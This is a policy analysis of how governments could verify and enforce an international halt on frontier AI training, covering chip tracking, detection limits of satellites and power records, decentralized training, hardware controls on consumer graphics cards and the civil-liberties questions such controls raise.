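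New chips are easier to control because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors follow each chip from the factory through packaging and testing to a monitored site. Governments would normally refuse transfers to anywhere else and stop production at any factory they could not track. If that failed, they could halt all production. Tracking works at any threshold, although each lost shipment matters more as the threshold falls. Secret factories for advanced chips are not feasible today because they would be too large and complex. They might become feasible if much simpler chips were enough for a violation, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a factory would still be easier to find than the clusters it supplied.

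In 2023 Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Running 10,000 H100s takes roughly 10 MW. Many of these data centres hold no AI chips, but a threshold that covered the smaller sites could still multiply inspectors' work many times over. Moving chips into declared facilities would limit the number of sites, but of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only MIRI's draft requires it.

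Koopmanschap and Barten expect these measures to be sufficient, but nobody has tried them together. Baker, Kulp and colleagues are more cautious in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews. They describe six layers of verification: security features inside chips, devices that read network traffic, sensors for power and similar signals, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They think operators could probably get round the chip features and external devices until researchers have made substantial progress on them. Until then, governments might have to switch off chips they could not check, which would be reliable but would also stop a lot of legitimate work.

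### What satellites and power records show

Inspectors do not know where hidden capacity is, so they depend on signs that a building contains a data centre. AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so cooling equipment is the most useful sign. The table shows how the signs fade as sites shrink. The first three rows use figures from Koopmanschap and Barten, and the row for 16 H100s applies their figure of about 1 kW per chip. The last column assumes that the chips run at half capacity in 16-bit arithmetic.

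| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Data centres at least this large | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 | About 2 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hotel | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | About 3 weeks |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 | About 8 months |
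| 16 | 16 kW | Nothing distinctive | No estimate | About 4 years |

A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, but its cooling equipment is unusually large for a building of that size. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Cooling towers are no longer economic at 1,000 H100s, so a site with that many uses air-cooled chillers, which are also common on hospitals, supermarkets and mid-size offices. A site with 100 H100s fits inside a 12-metre container and needs the kind of air conditioning found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

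Koopmanschap and Barten base the 10,000 figure largely on a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below 10 MW, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. The smallest was a university cluster. Four misses are too few to show where detection starts to fail, and the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that one analysis cannot establish the smallest detectable site, and that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. But the cooling data suggest that satellite searches would fail somewhere between 1 and 10 MW even with a better program.

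Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre draws roughly constant power day and night, as do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, while most commercial buildings use less at night. The American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. An electricity company can see a constant load of 10 MW, but that does not prove that a site has AI chips. At 1 MW, a data centre's load resembles that of a cold-storage warehouse or a large hospital, and at 100 kW it is one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers. Inspectors also need the electricity company's cooperation, which a hostile government could refuse. Satellites need no such permission, while drones and aircraft can record more detail but need access to the country's airspace.

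Combining satellite images with power records would help, because a building with ordinary cooling might still use an unusual amount of power. Sensors that detect vibrations, noise or electromagnetic emissions add less because they have to be close to a site, which makes them better for checking a suspected site than for searching a country. Intercepting communications reveals little about a training run because most of the traffic stays inside the cluster.

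All of these estimates assume that the owner is not hiding the site. If the owner is hiding it, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They stress that this range is very uncertain.

The limit also depends on a site's megawatts, not its computing power, and chips do more computing per megawatt every year. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's data centre in Omaha had 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of power for its computers in September 2026, or about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt. It projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or about 2,300 per megawatt. At that density, a 10 MW site would hold 23,000 H100-equivalents. Satellites would then miss much more computing power than they do today, unless the halt kept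 such chips out of unmonitored sites.

The 10,000 figure is also a poor guide to which training runs inspectors could stop, because a small site can do a large run if its owner waits long enough. In a year, 10,000 H100s at half capacity perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. At that rate, a run of 10^27 FLOP, the threshold for a ban in *A Narrow Path* and in Aguirre's proposal, would take about 63,000 H100s a full year. Satellites could probably find a site of that size. But a 1,000-H100 site that looks like a hotel from above could exceed MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three weeks.

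Better algorithms would also reduce the protection that satellites give to the higher caps. If a dangerous model needed 10^27 FLOP when the halt began and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, 10,000 H100s could train one in a year or less before the halt was two years old. With a 1.7-fold gain each year, that would take about three and a half years of progress, and with a 1.2-fold gain about ten. If a dangerous model needed only 10^26 FLOP at the start, 10,000 H100s would already be enough.

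### Following chips instead of buildings

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking AI chips rather than data centres, partly because physical detection is weak. A government that knows who bought each chip can ask the buyer where it is, even if the building that houses it looks ordinary.

The best public accounts come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which divides estimated chip sales among companies and groups of customers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to owners in China and nearly 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these, leaving about a million chips missing. They treat that as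 a rough upper bound on the largest possible hidden cluster.

Knowing who owns the chips is not enough to locate them. Epoch AI has located sites that hold only 15% of the 20.2 million, although it looked only for large sites. It finds sites through public documents and satellite images, then estimates their capacity from cooling equipment and other evidence. Its ownership data come from company disclosures and analysts' estimates, and do not show who uses the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so a government could account for most of it by dealing with five companies.

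Governments could account for chips better than Epoch AI can, because they could demand sales and customs records. But even very good accounting would not be enough to enforce the MIRI limit. If governments traced 99.9% of the chips, the roughly 20,000 still missing could fill more than 1,200 clusters of 16 chips. The same accounting would be much more reassuring under a limit of 10,000 H100s, because the missing chips could fill only two sites of that size.

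Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if governments track all new chips, they need to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement starts. That is true if the threshold stays the same. If it falls, clusters that owners could legally leave undeclared become illegal. For example, if MIRI's limit went from 16 to 8 H100s, inspectors would have to find every owner of 9 to 16 H100s. This would be much easier if governments had registered every AI chip sale from the beginning, including sales for clusters too small to need monitoring.

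### What people and inspections can add

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways of checking compliance, drawing on precedents in arms control and financial regulation. Some, such as inspections, need permission from the country under suspicion, while others, such as analysing customs data, do not. A few would require changes to the chips.

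Customs records can show that a region is importing more AI chips than its declared data centres need, and banks can report unusual purchases of AI hardware. In the early 2010s, a bank's report led investigators to an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million. The State Department already makes similar checks on American arms exports through its Blue Lantern programme, before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. These methods suit large purchases, but 16 H100s cost about $500,000, which is not an unusual amount for a company or university to spend on computers.

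Whistleblowers can reveal things that satellites cannot see, such as the purpose of a training run. The American Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. After Merrill Lynch agreed in 2016 to a $415 million settlement for misusing customers' money, three people who had reported the misuse shared $83 million. Wasil and colleagues suggest that AI whistleblowers could receive similar rewards, anonymous ways to report, and legal protection. Scher and colleagues say governments may need an agreement to ensure that whistleblowers who flee persecution qualify for protection abroad.

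How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know about a project. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. Those lists probably leave out many others who could report a violation, such as construction workers and suppliers' staff. But a handful of people could run 16 H100s, and if they were all loyal to the project, there might be nobody to report it. Interviews with staff have the same weakness. Baker and colleagues consider these personnel methods the quickest to introduce but say their effectiveness is unclear. Their analysis covers operations that use thousands of AI chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users, so it does not show that their six layers of verification would work at MIRI's scale of 16 H100s.

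Intelligence agencies have more sources, including informants and intercepted messages. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China would each keep checking independently, and the treaty's technical body would share all its information with both. The draft borrows from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites and similar means of verification. The size of the smallest cluster agencies could find is secret, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate it. An agency might well find a particular small cluster through an informant, but it could hardly guarantee finding them all.

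Inspectors could then visit sites identified by other evidence. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice "challenge" inspections, and MIRI's draft includes something similar. But inspections cannot replace a search, because there are too many sites to visit. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed 18 inspections a year. At that rate, visiting each of 10,000 data centres once would take more than 500 years. An AI inspectorate would need far more staff and would still depend mostly on tips.

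Koopmanschap and Barten consider only what is technically possible and leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. These problems could stop enforcement well before the technical limits do, because many of the methods need a government's consent or private records. Koopmanschap and Barten also do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's inspectors, or what would happen after someone found a violation.

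Inspectors can deter violations without being certain to catch them. A company that risks losing its business may obey even if the chance of getting caught is only one in three. Someone with less to lose may not, and more such people could break the rules once small clusters are enough. Baker and colleagues note that a determined violator will look for the weakest part of a regime, so the regime's chance of catching a violation is roughly that of its weakest part. They conclude that governments probably cannot indefinitely prevent violations at a fixed level of compute or capability.

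### Training spread over many small sites

The estimates so far assume that a training run takes place on one site. Large companies are already planning to connect data centres in different regions, but each of those sites would be big enough for satellites to see. Training over the ordinary internet is a greater problem for a halt, because each participant could be small.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that with simple methods of decentralized training, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years to train at 60 Mbit/s, a typical home upload speed. Newer methods need far less communication. In DiLoCo, for example, each computer trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the computers combine their results, which cuts the traffic about 500-fold. Compressing the results cuts it further. But these methods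 waste compute. Going from one participant to eight reduces performance about as much as losing a third of the compute, and Epoch AI estimates that 10,000 participants would need about six times as many operations as a single site.

The largest models trained over the internet by December 2025 took between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousand times less than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. But the compute used in such runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about 5-fold for frontier training. If both rates continued through 2026, the gap would shrink to about 250-fold. Epoch AI does not expect internet training to reach the frontier this decade, because organisers would struggle to gather enough chips.

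Under a halt, however, the relevant comparison is with the legal limit. All of these runs were above MIRI's 10^22 FLOP approval threshold, and the largest was more than half the size of a run MIRI would prohibit. Covenant AI's Templar, the largest active network Epoch AI found, was performing 9 × 10^17 useful FLOP/s. At that speed it could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 13 days. A network matching the peak speed of Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is 20 times MIRI's limit but only a fiftieth of the 10^27 in the looser proposals. This estimate is generous, since *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that Folding@home's raw speed does not translate directly into AI training.

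Distributed training weakens any limit on the size of a site. MIRI's definition of a cluster would cover a dispersed run, but an inspector at one site would see a small, apparently legal cluster and would have to know about the others to recognise the violation. Four clusters of 16 H100s, each within the limit, could together perform 10^24 FLOP in a year, before allowing for the efficiency lost by splitting the work between sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that if distributed training keeps scaling up, large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. It also cites the sceptic Mueller, who thinks controlling AI compute would require total control of the world's distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic.

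Today's public networks are not hard to find, because they advertise for participants and publish their results. Baker and colleagues expect that a network of thousands of consumer devices would defeat monitoring of AI chips but would also involve many accomplices, any of whom might report it. The chance of a report would be lower for one organisation with a few dozen small sites, which would not have to recruit strangers. It would also fall if better algorithms let a run use fewer machines.

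Consumer graphics cards could join such networks despite their small memory, because some newer methods split the model itself among the participants. Pluralis Research has trained a model with 7.5 billion weights this way on a volunteer network. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 20.2 million chips excludes consumer cards. If gaming cards became useful for dangerous training, governments would have to trace many more machines, most of them in private homes.

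## What would it take to control consumer hardware?

The drafts of a halt leave ordinary home computers alone, but the MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, would already cover large collections of gaming cards. It counts hardware as an AI chip if people can effectively repurpose it for AI, whatever its makers designed it for. Anyone who linked at least 38 RTX 5090s, Nvidia's fastest gaming card, would exceed the limit of 16 H100-equivalents and have to move them to a monitored facility.

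Controls on individual computers would become necessary only if better algorithms made it possible to train a dangerous AI model on one or a few graphics cards. The mildest control would be to record who buys what, and the strictest would be to recall machines people already own.

### Purchase records and licences

Al Ramiah and colleagues want sellers of computing power to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. They also want a global registry of chips and checks on chips' locations after sale. Under the MIRI draft, governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, which is three RTX 5090s. Buyers would not have to register every such chip, partly because Scher and colleagues expect few to be unaccounted for once governments have catalogued the larger clusters.

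Recording a sale would be cheap, since a shop would only have to note the buyer's identity and the card's serial number. The difficulty is the number of sales. Jon Peddie Research, a market analysis firm, counted about 35 million desktop graphics cards shipped in 2024, more than all the frontier AI chips in the world in 2026. That count excludes laptops and games consoles, which also contain graphics processors. Records would reveal a company that ordered 40 cards at once, but 19 people who bought two each would own 38 without anyone passing the reporting limit. Second-hand sales would also go unrecorded unless private sellers had to report them.

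Under a licensing system, buyers would need permission before they could get a graphics card. Governments could begin with the fastest cards, so that most gamers wouldn't need a licence, and extend the rule to slower cards as algorithms improved. The expense would come from checking applicants and renewing licences, and it would grow with each extension. What the checks would look for is also unclear. A criminal record is a poor guide to whether somebody will train an AI model, and a legitimate buyer could later sell or lend the card.

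### Limits built into new cards

Three companies (Nvidia, AMD and Intel) design nearly all the graphics processors in PCs, so governments could impose limits at the design stage without dealing with individual buyers. The simplest would be a limit on speed. American export rules already score chips by multiplying their speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores 15,840 and an RTX 5090 about 6,700. If no new gaming card could score above 4,800, a violator would need 53 new cards, instead of 38 RTX 5090s, to match 16 H100s. That is a modest obstacle, and the limit would also deny faster new cards to people who use them for games, film editing or science.

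A limit on links would restrict the connections that let chips work together. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., 2024), a paper from the research organisation RAND, examines one version called the "fixed set". Chips in a fixed set exchange data at full speed with a few approved partners and only slowly with any others. Gamers would hardly notice, because they seldom connect machines for heavy computing.

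The fixed set would also restrict gaming cards less than data-centre chips. Gaming cards already lack a fast link, and newer methods of training over the internet need little communication. If machines training the 40-billion-weight model discussed earlier exchanged results only once every 500 steps, a 1 Gbit/s home connection would delay them by about 1.3 seconds a step on average. A card would have to restrict ordinary network traffic to stop that. A cap on memory might work better, because each participant must still hold a large model or a large part of one. But it would also limit the models that people can run at home, and the MIRI draft is meant to allow people to run existing models.

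Manufacturers could instead try to make cards detect AI training and slow it down. This is hard because modern graphics cards use small neural networks to sharpen images and fill in frames in games, so they do the same kind of arithmetic for games as for training. Training has a distinctive pattern over time, but a card would have to identify it even though its owner could change the software.

### Chips that need permission to run

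Under offline licensing, each chip would count the computing it does and contain a key for checking digital signatures. A regulator would sign a licence allowing one specific chip to do a certain amount of computing. When the chip reached that limit, it would stop or slow down until its owner loaded a new licence. The owner could load the licence from a memory stick, so the chip would not need an internet connection.

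Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, an idea that James Petrie and colleagues developed in 2024 and 2025, would put a second, secure processor beside the AI chip, inside a casing that detects tampering. The processor would check the chip's instructions and data against a set of rules, which governments could agree to update without replacing the chip. It might, for example, allow inference but block training runs above a threshold.

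The people who design these mechanisms mostly have data centres in mind. Petrie and colleagues write about AI accelerators. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, deals with exported AI chips. Aguirre would build caps into "AI-specialized chips" and compares the caps to the security features of modern phones. Al Ramiah and colleagues focus on large clusters and concede that the hardware changes are not ready. The RAND paper comes closest to consumer products because it looks for features that could exempt a chip from American export licensing, which covers the fastest gaming cards.

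The CNAS report estimates that mechanisms able to resist a capable state that fears getting caught would take two to five years to develop, with weaker versions available in months. Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress in the year after the report appeared and still use the two-to-five-year figure. They think governments could then retrofit existing chips in one or two years, provided they already knew where the chips were. Governments usually know where data-centre chips are, but they have no list of where home machines are.

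Manufacturers can build this sort of control into ordinary products at scale. Since 2013, for example, Apple has been able to stop a stolen iPhone from being reactivated without its owner's password. But that lock protects the owner from a thief, whereas a training limit would restrict the owner, who would have the machine at home and unlimited time to experiment on it. CNAS's estimate of 2–5 years is for chips that inspectors might visit, and the chance of a visit would make tampering riskier.

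Mistakes would also matter more. If 100 million home machines needed a new licence every month and the system wrongly refused one in a thousand, it would lock 100,000 people out of their computers each month. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Nvidia has a commercial interest in that position, but the risk is real. In 2022 a criminal group stole data from Nvidia, including certificates for signing its software, which other criminals then used to make malware look legitimate. Someone who stole a regulator's signing keys could license any machine or, depending on the design, shut down a great many.

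### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Location checks are further advanced, though only for AI chips sold abroad. A server sends a signal to the chip, which returns a signed reply, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ ½ × signal speed × round-trip time

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 km from it. Delaying the reply can only make the chip look further away. This method is precise enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia is not in Beijing, but not to identify the house it is in.

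The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify where advanced chips are, to stop smuggling to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods in the draft: inspections of facilities, statements by companies, and signals of the kind just described. The signals are the hardest to evade. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found in September that they would also be the cheapest, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

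The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. He has nothing from them in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's later conduct makes his account more believable. On 30 November it announced that some AI cloud companies outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence tool to verify their chips' locations, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, about half a per cent of the world's frontier AI chips.

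The bill was still not law on 3 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote in March (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026), and by November the Senate had put it into its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). The leaders of both parties in the House support adding chip restrictions to the final text (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Support grew after reports about Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under investigation for alleged smuggling. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an advocacy group estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the pending chip measures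 will pass.

As introduced, the bill covered products by their export classification, which would have included the fastest gaming cards as well as data-centre chips. But it concerned exports, so it would not have helped the government locate cards that Americans bought domestically. It also would not have let anyone switch off a chip found in the wrong place. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require operators of advanced processors to have licences and each processor to verify its licence before connecting. That is close to the permission system a halt would need, though Foster's purpose is export control and he has spoken only of advanced processors.

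### Machines already in people's homes

Most of these measures apply to new products, but hundreds of millions of PCs, laptops and consoles would already be in use when a halt began. The table shows which hardware each measure would cover.

| Measure | Who would notice it | Effect on machines already sold |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase records | Buyers, or only bulk buyers | None until somebody resells them |
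| Licences to own fast cards | Owners of cards above a set speed | Depends on owners coming forward |
| Speed, memory or link limits | Everyone who buys a new machine | None |
| Periodic authorisation | Every user of a new chip | None without new firmware or hardware |
| Location checks | Users of chips that can answer signals | Possible on some chips through software updates |
| Recall | Every owner of a listed machine | Removes the machines that owners hand in |

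A software update could add some restrictions to old machines, but the owner would have to install it. Scher and colleagues make this point about data centres, where an owner who has hidden a chip can decline to update it. A home user could do the same by keeping the machine offline.

Without a recall, old machines would disappear only as they wore out. If they stay in use for about eight years, a rule that took effect in 2027 would cover nearly all machines by the mid-2030s. That would be soon enough if a research ban held algorithmic progress to 1.2-fold a year, because PCs would then take two decades or more to match what 16 H100s can do today. If algorithms improved threefold a year, PCs would catch up in about four years, when roughly half the machines in use would still predate the rule. So governments would have to require limits in new machines well before home computers looked dangerous,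 when the public would see least reason for them.

A recall could work faster but would cost far more. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Buying back 100 million machines at $500 each would cost $50 billion, and owners of an RTX 5090, which cost $9,400 in October 2026, would expect much more than $500. Australia's gun buyback in 1996 and 1997, one of the larger recalls of private property on record, collected about 650,000 guns, a tiny fraction of the number of graphics cards.

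Inspectors would then have to make sure the machines stayed out of use. The MIRI draft treats a broken AI chip as a working one until officials certify its destruction, and it bans salvaging parts without permission. These rules are reasonable for a data centre, but in a home they would make it illegal to throw away a dead graphics card.

### Export limits that ordinary computers overtook

Governments have tried to control general-purpose machines before. In the 1990s the United States limited exports of fast computers to countries such as China and Russia because buyers might use them to design weapons. From 1996, the limit for civilian buyers in those countries was 7,000 million theoretical operations a second. As ordinary computers caught up, Washington raised it to 12,300 in 1999, 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002, a 27-fold increase in six years. In 1999 Apple advertised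 its Power Mac G4 desktop computer as so fast that the government classed it as a weapon.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, criticised both the increases in the limits and the limits themselves. In 1998 it found that a study central to the 1996 policy had too little evidence for its claim that such computers could no longer be controlled. By December 2000 it had concluded that the control system was ineffective, partly because a buyer could link many permitted computers into one powerful machine.

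A halt would face the same two pressures, since consumer products keep getting faster and people can combine them. But the American limits of the 1990s restricted only foreign buyers and were meant to preserve a lead. The government could raise them each time the market outgrew them and still keep the best machines from its rivals. Under a halt, the limit would have to fall instead.

### The RTX 4090 and China

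Since October 2023, American export rules have applied to gaming cards too. Chips that score 4,800 or more under the formula described above generally need a licence for sale to China, and the RTX 4090 scores about 5,280. Within weeks, Nvidia announced the RTX 4090 D for Chinese customers, with about 10% fewer processing cores and a score just below the limit. A later version of the RTX 5090 for China also had less memory, 24 GB instead of 32 GB.

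The rules show that a government can restrict some products in a consumer range and not others, and that a manufacturer will redesign its cards to comply. Enforcement was weaker after the cards were sold. By late 2023 journalists were reporting that Chinese workshops had taken RTX 4090 chips off their gaming boards and rebuilt them for AI servers. Chinese companies have also repeatedly got round the limits on data-centre chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Nvidia calls the diversion of controlled products "a drop in the ocean" beside the capacity China already has.

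Leaks are a bigger problem for a halt than for an export policy. If a tenth of the banned cards reach China, the export policy still makes Chinese AI development slower and more expensive. Under a halt, the leaked tenth could be enough for the one training run the halt was meant to prevent. The export rules also leave Americans free to buy as many RTX 4090s as they like, so they don't show how consumers would react to a domestic limit.

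### Nvidia's mining limiter

In February 2021 Nvidia released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum cryptocurrency mining and halved the card's mining speed. Nvidia wanted gamers to get cards that miners had been buying up, and in May it extended the limiter to other models. The limiter failed early on, when Nvidia published a test version of its driver that mistakenly left it out. By August, mining software had raised the newer cards from about half of their full mining speed to about 70%, and by May 2022 it had restored full speed.

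Nvidia's limiter on Ethereum mining is the closest technical precedent for a limit on AI training. Nvidia designed both the hardware and the software, the cards were new, and the limiter targeted a single, well-known calculation. People who stood to earn a modest amount per card still defeated it in about a year. AI training is more varied than Ethereum mining and harder to recognise.

The comparison may be too pessimistic, because Nvidia was protecting its reputation with gamers and had little reason to spend heavily on security. Bypassing the limiter was also legal for most users, and developers could publish their bypass tools openly. A halt could bring criminal penalties, better-protected hardware and several years of preparation. These would deter most hobbyists, who do not depend on their cards for income. They would be less effective against a small group that wanted a dangerous model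 and needed to bypass the protections only on its own cards.

### Banknotes and gun parts

Banknote detection is the most successful precedent. Many colour copiers refuse to copy banknotes, and in 2003 Adobe added similar detection to Photoshop. More than two dozen central banks run the group that developed the software, and manufacturers adopted it voluntarily. Few people mind, because there is rarely a legitimate need to copy money.

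Central banks can print marks on banknotes for machines to recognise. A dangerous training run carries no such mark, and a violator can freely rearrange the calculation. Detection has not ended home counterfeiting either. The Secret Service found that inkjet and laser printers produced nearly 60% of the counterfeit dollars recovered in the United States in 2013, up from less than 1% in 1995. Detection that stops only casual copying is still worthwhile for banknotes because an economy can absorb some false ones.

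American legislators have recently tried to extend the idea to guns. A New York bill of 2025 would require a criminal background check for anyone buying a 3D printer that can make a firearm. In 2026 legislators in California and Washington State proposed that new printers include software to recognise gun parts and block their printing, and New York's governor made a similar proposal. The California bill would ban sales of printers without approved detection from 2029. It is too early to tell whether the detection works.

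Detecting gun parts is more like detecting AI training than detecting banknotes is, because it requires working out what an object is for. A part can look like a harmless bracket, and its designer can change its shape or print it in pieces. Many 3D printers also run open-source software that owners can replace. But a printer at least receives the whole shape of a part. In a training run spread over many homes, each graphics card would process only its own share of the arithmetic, which would not reveal the run's size or purpose.

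All of these controls could do some good even if a few people evaded them. Scher and colleagues face a harder problem because they think a single superintelligence could kill everyone. But they doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. They set their cluster limit at 16 H100-equivalents partly to leave hobbyists alone, and they note that nobody would exceed it by accident with a few old gaming consoles. Their draft lets its technical body lower the limit to 8, which 19 RTX 5090s would exceed. It offers no plan for home machines below the limit and relies on the research ban to keep them harmless.

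## Which civil liberties would be at stake?

The research ban in MIRI's draft treaty would put the burden of a halt on tens of thousands of specialists instead of hundreds of millions of computer owners, but it would restrict publishing and teaching, which many constitutions protect strongly. If the ban failed and governments started policing home computers, they would also face protections for privacy and property. In the United States, a treaty would not override any of these protections, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that no international agreement can free the government from constitutional limits.

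The table shows whom each measure would affect as the limit on unmonitored hardware fell.

| Liberty and measure | Limit of 16 H100s | Limit of a few H100s | Limit of one PC | Main legal limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech: bans on publishing and teaching some research | Company and university researchers | Open-source developers too | Anyone who posts training code | First Amendment; EU freedom of research |
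| Privacy: inspections, power records, location checks | Data-centre operators | University departments, small firms, some hobbyists | Most households | Fourth Amendment; Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights |
| Work and association: interviews, employment monitoring | Former frontier researchers | Researchers in neighbouring fields | Programmers in general | First and Fifth Amendments |
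| Property: registration, licences, remote shut-off | Owners of large clusters | Owners of AI servers | Owners of PCs and consoles | Due process; compensation for seized property |

### Publishing and teaching

American courts rarely allow prior restraint, which is when a government blocks publication in advance. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The draft treaty's ban on publishing restricted AI research would have to overcome the courts' presumption against prior restraint.

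Scher and colleagues cite nuclear secrecy as a precedent. Under the "born secret" rule in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, all data on making atomic weapons or producing fissionable material are secret from the moment someone creates them, even if that person has never seen a government document. The data stay secret until officials decide that publication is safe. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled whether the rule is constitutional.

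The closest test came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland wrote it from public sources and interviews, but in *United States v. Progressive* a federal judge blocked its publication. He reasoned that a mistaken ruling for the magazine could contribute to nuclear war, while a mistaken ruling for the government would infringe the freedom of the press. The government dropped the case about six months later because other people had published much the same information, and the article appeared. No higher court ruled on the question.

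A government defending an AI research ban could use the judge's reasoning almost unchanged, with extinction in place of nuclear war. But the injunction blocked publication of one article for half a year, in a field where the government had made most of the discoveries. Companies and universities made most of those in AI, which Scher and colleagues concede makes a ban harder. Courts would also ask whether the ban was narrow enough, since a rule against research that makes general-purpose AI much cheaper to train could cover a good deal of ordinary computer science.

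Encryption is a closer comparison because the government was restricting code. Until 1996 the State Department treated encryption software as a military product, and posting it online required an export licence. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that his source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing.

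Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. Officials told him he could export a textbook chapter on paper without a licence but would need one for an electronic copy that contained the code. In 2000 an appeals court held in his case that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that the government may still regulate what code does if the rule serves a substantial interest and does not aim to suppress expression.

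Neither ruling binds the whole country, but they suggest that a ban on releasing model weights or training software would be easier to defend than a ban on scientific papers. Banning only weights and software would not be enough for a halt, because skilled readers can rebuild many methods from a description. The government could stop funding the research, but American courts would make it much harder to stop people from publishing.

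As limits tightened, the ban would affect more people. If a home computer could train a dangerous model, a hobbyist's training code could matter as much as a company's. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, had 8 million users in April 2025.

The legal obstacles also differ between countries. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research from constraint but permits limits that are necessary and proportionate. Unlike American courts, Chinese courts cannot strike down laws as unconstitutional, so an American ruling could leave the United States unable to carry out a ban that China was still enforcing.

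Scientists sometimes agree to limit their own research. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. Voluntary agreements like this raise no constitutional question, but they bind only the people who make them.

### Inspecting companies and homes

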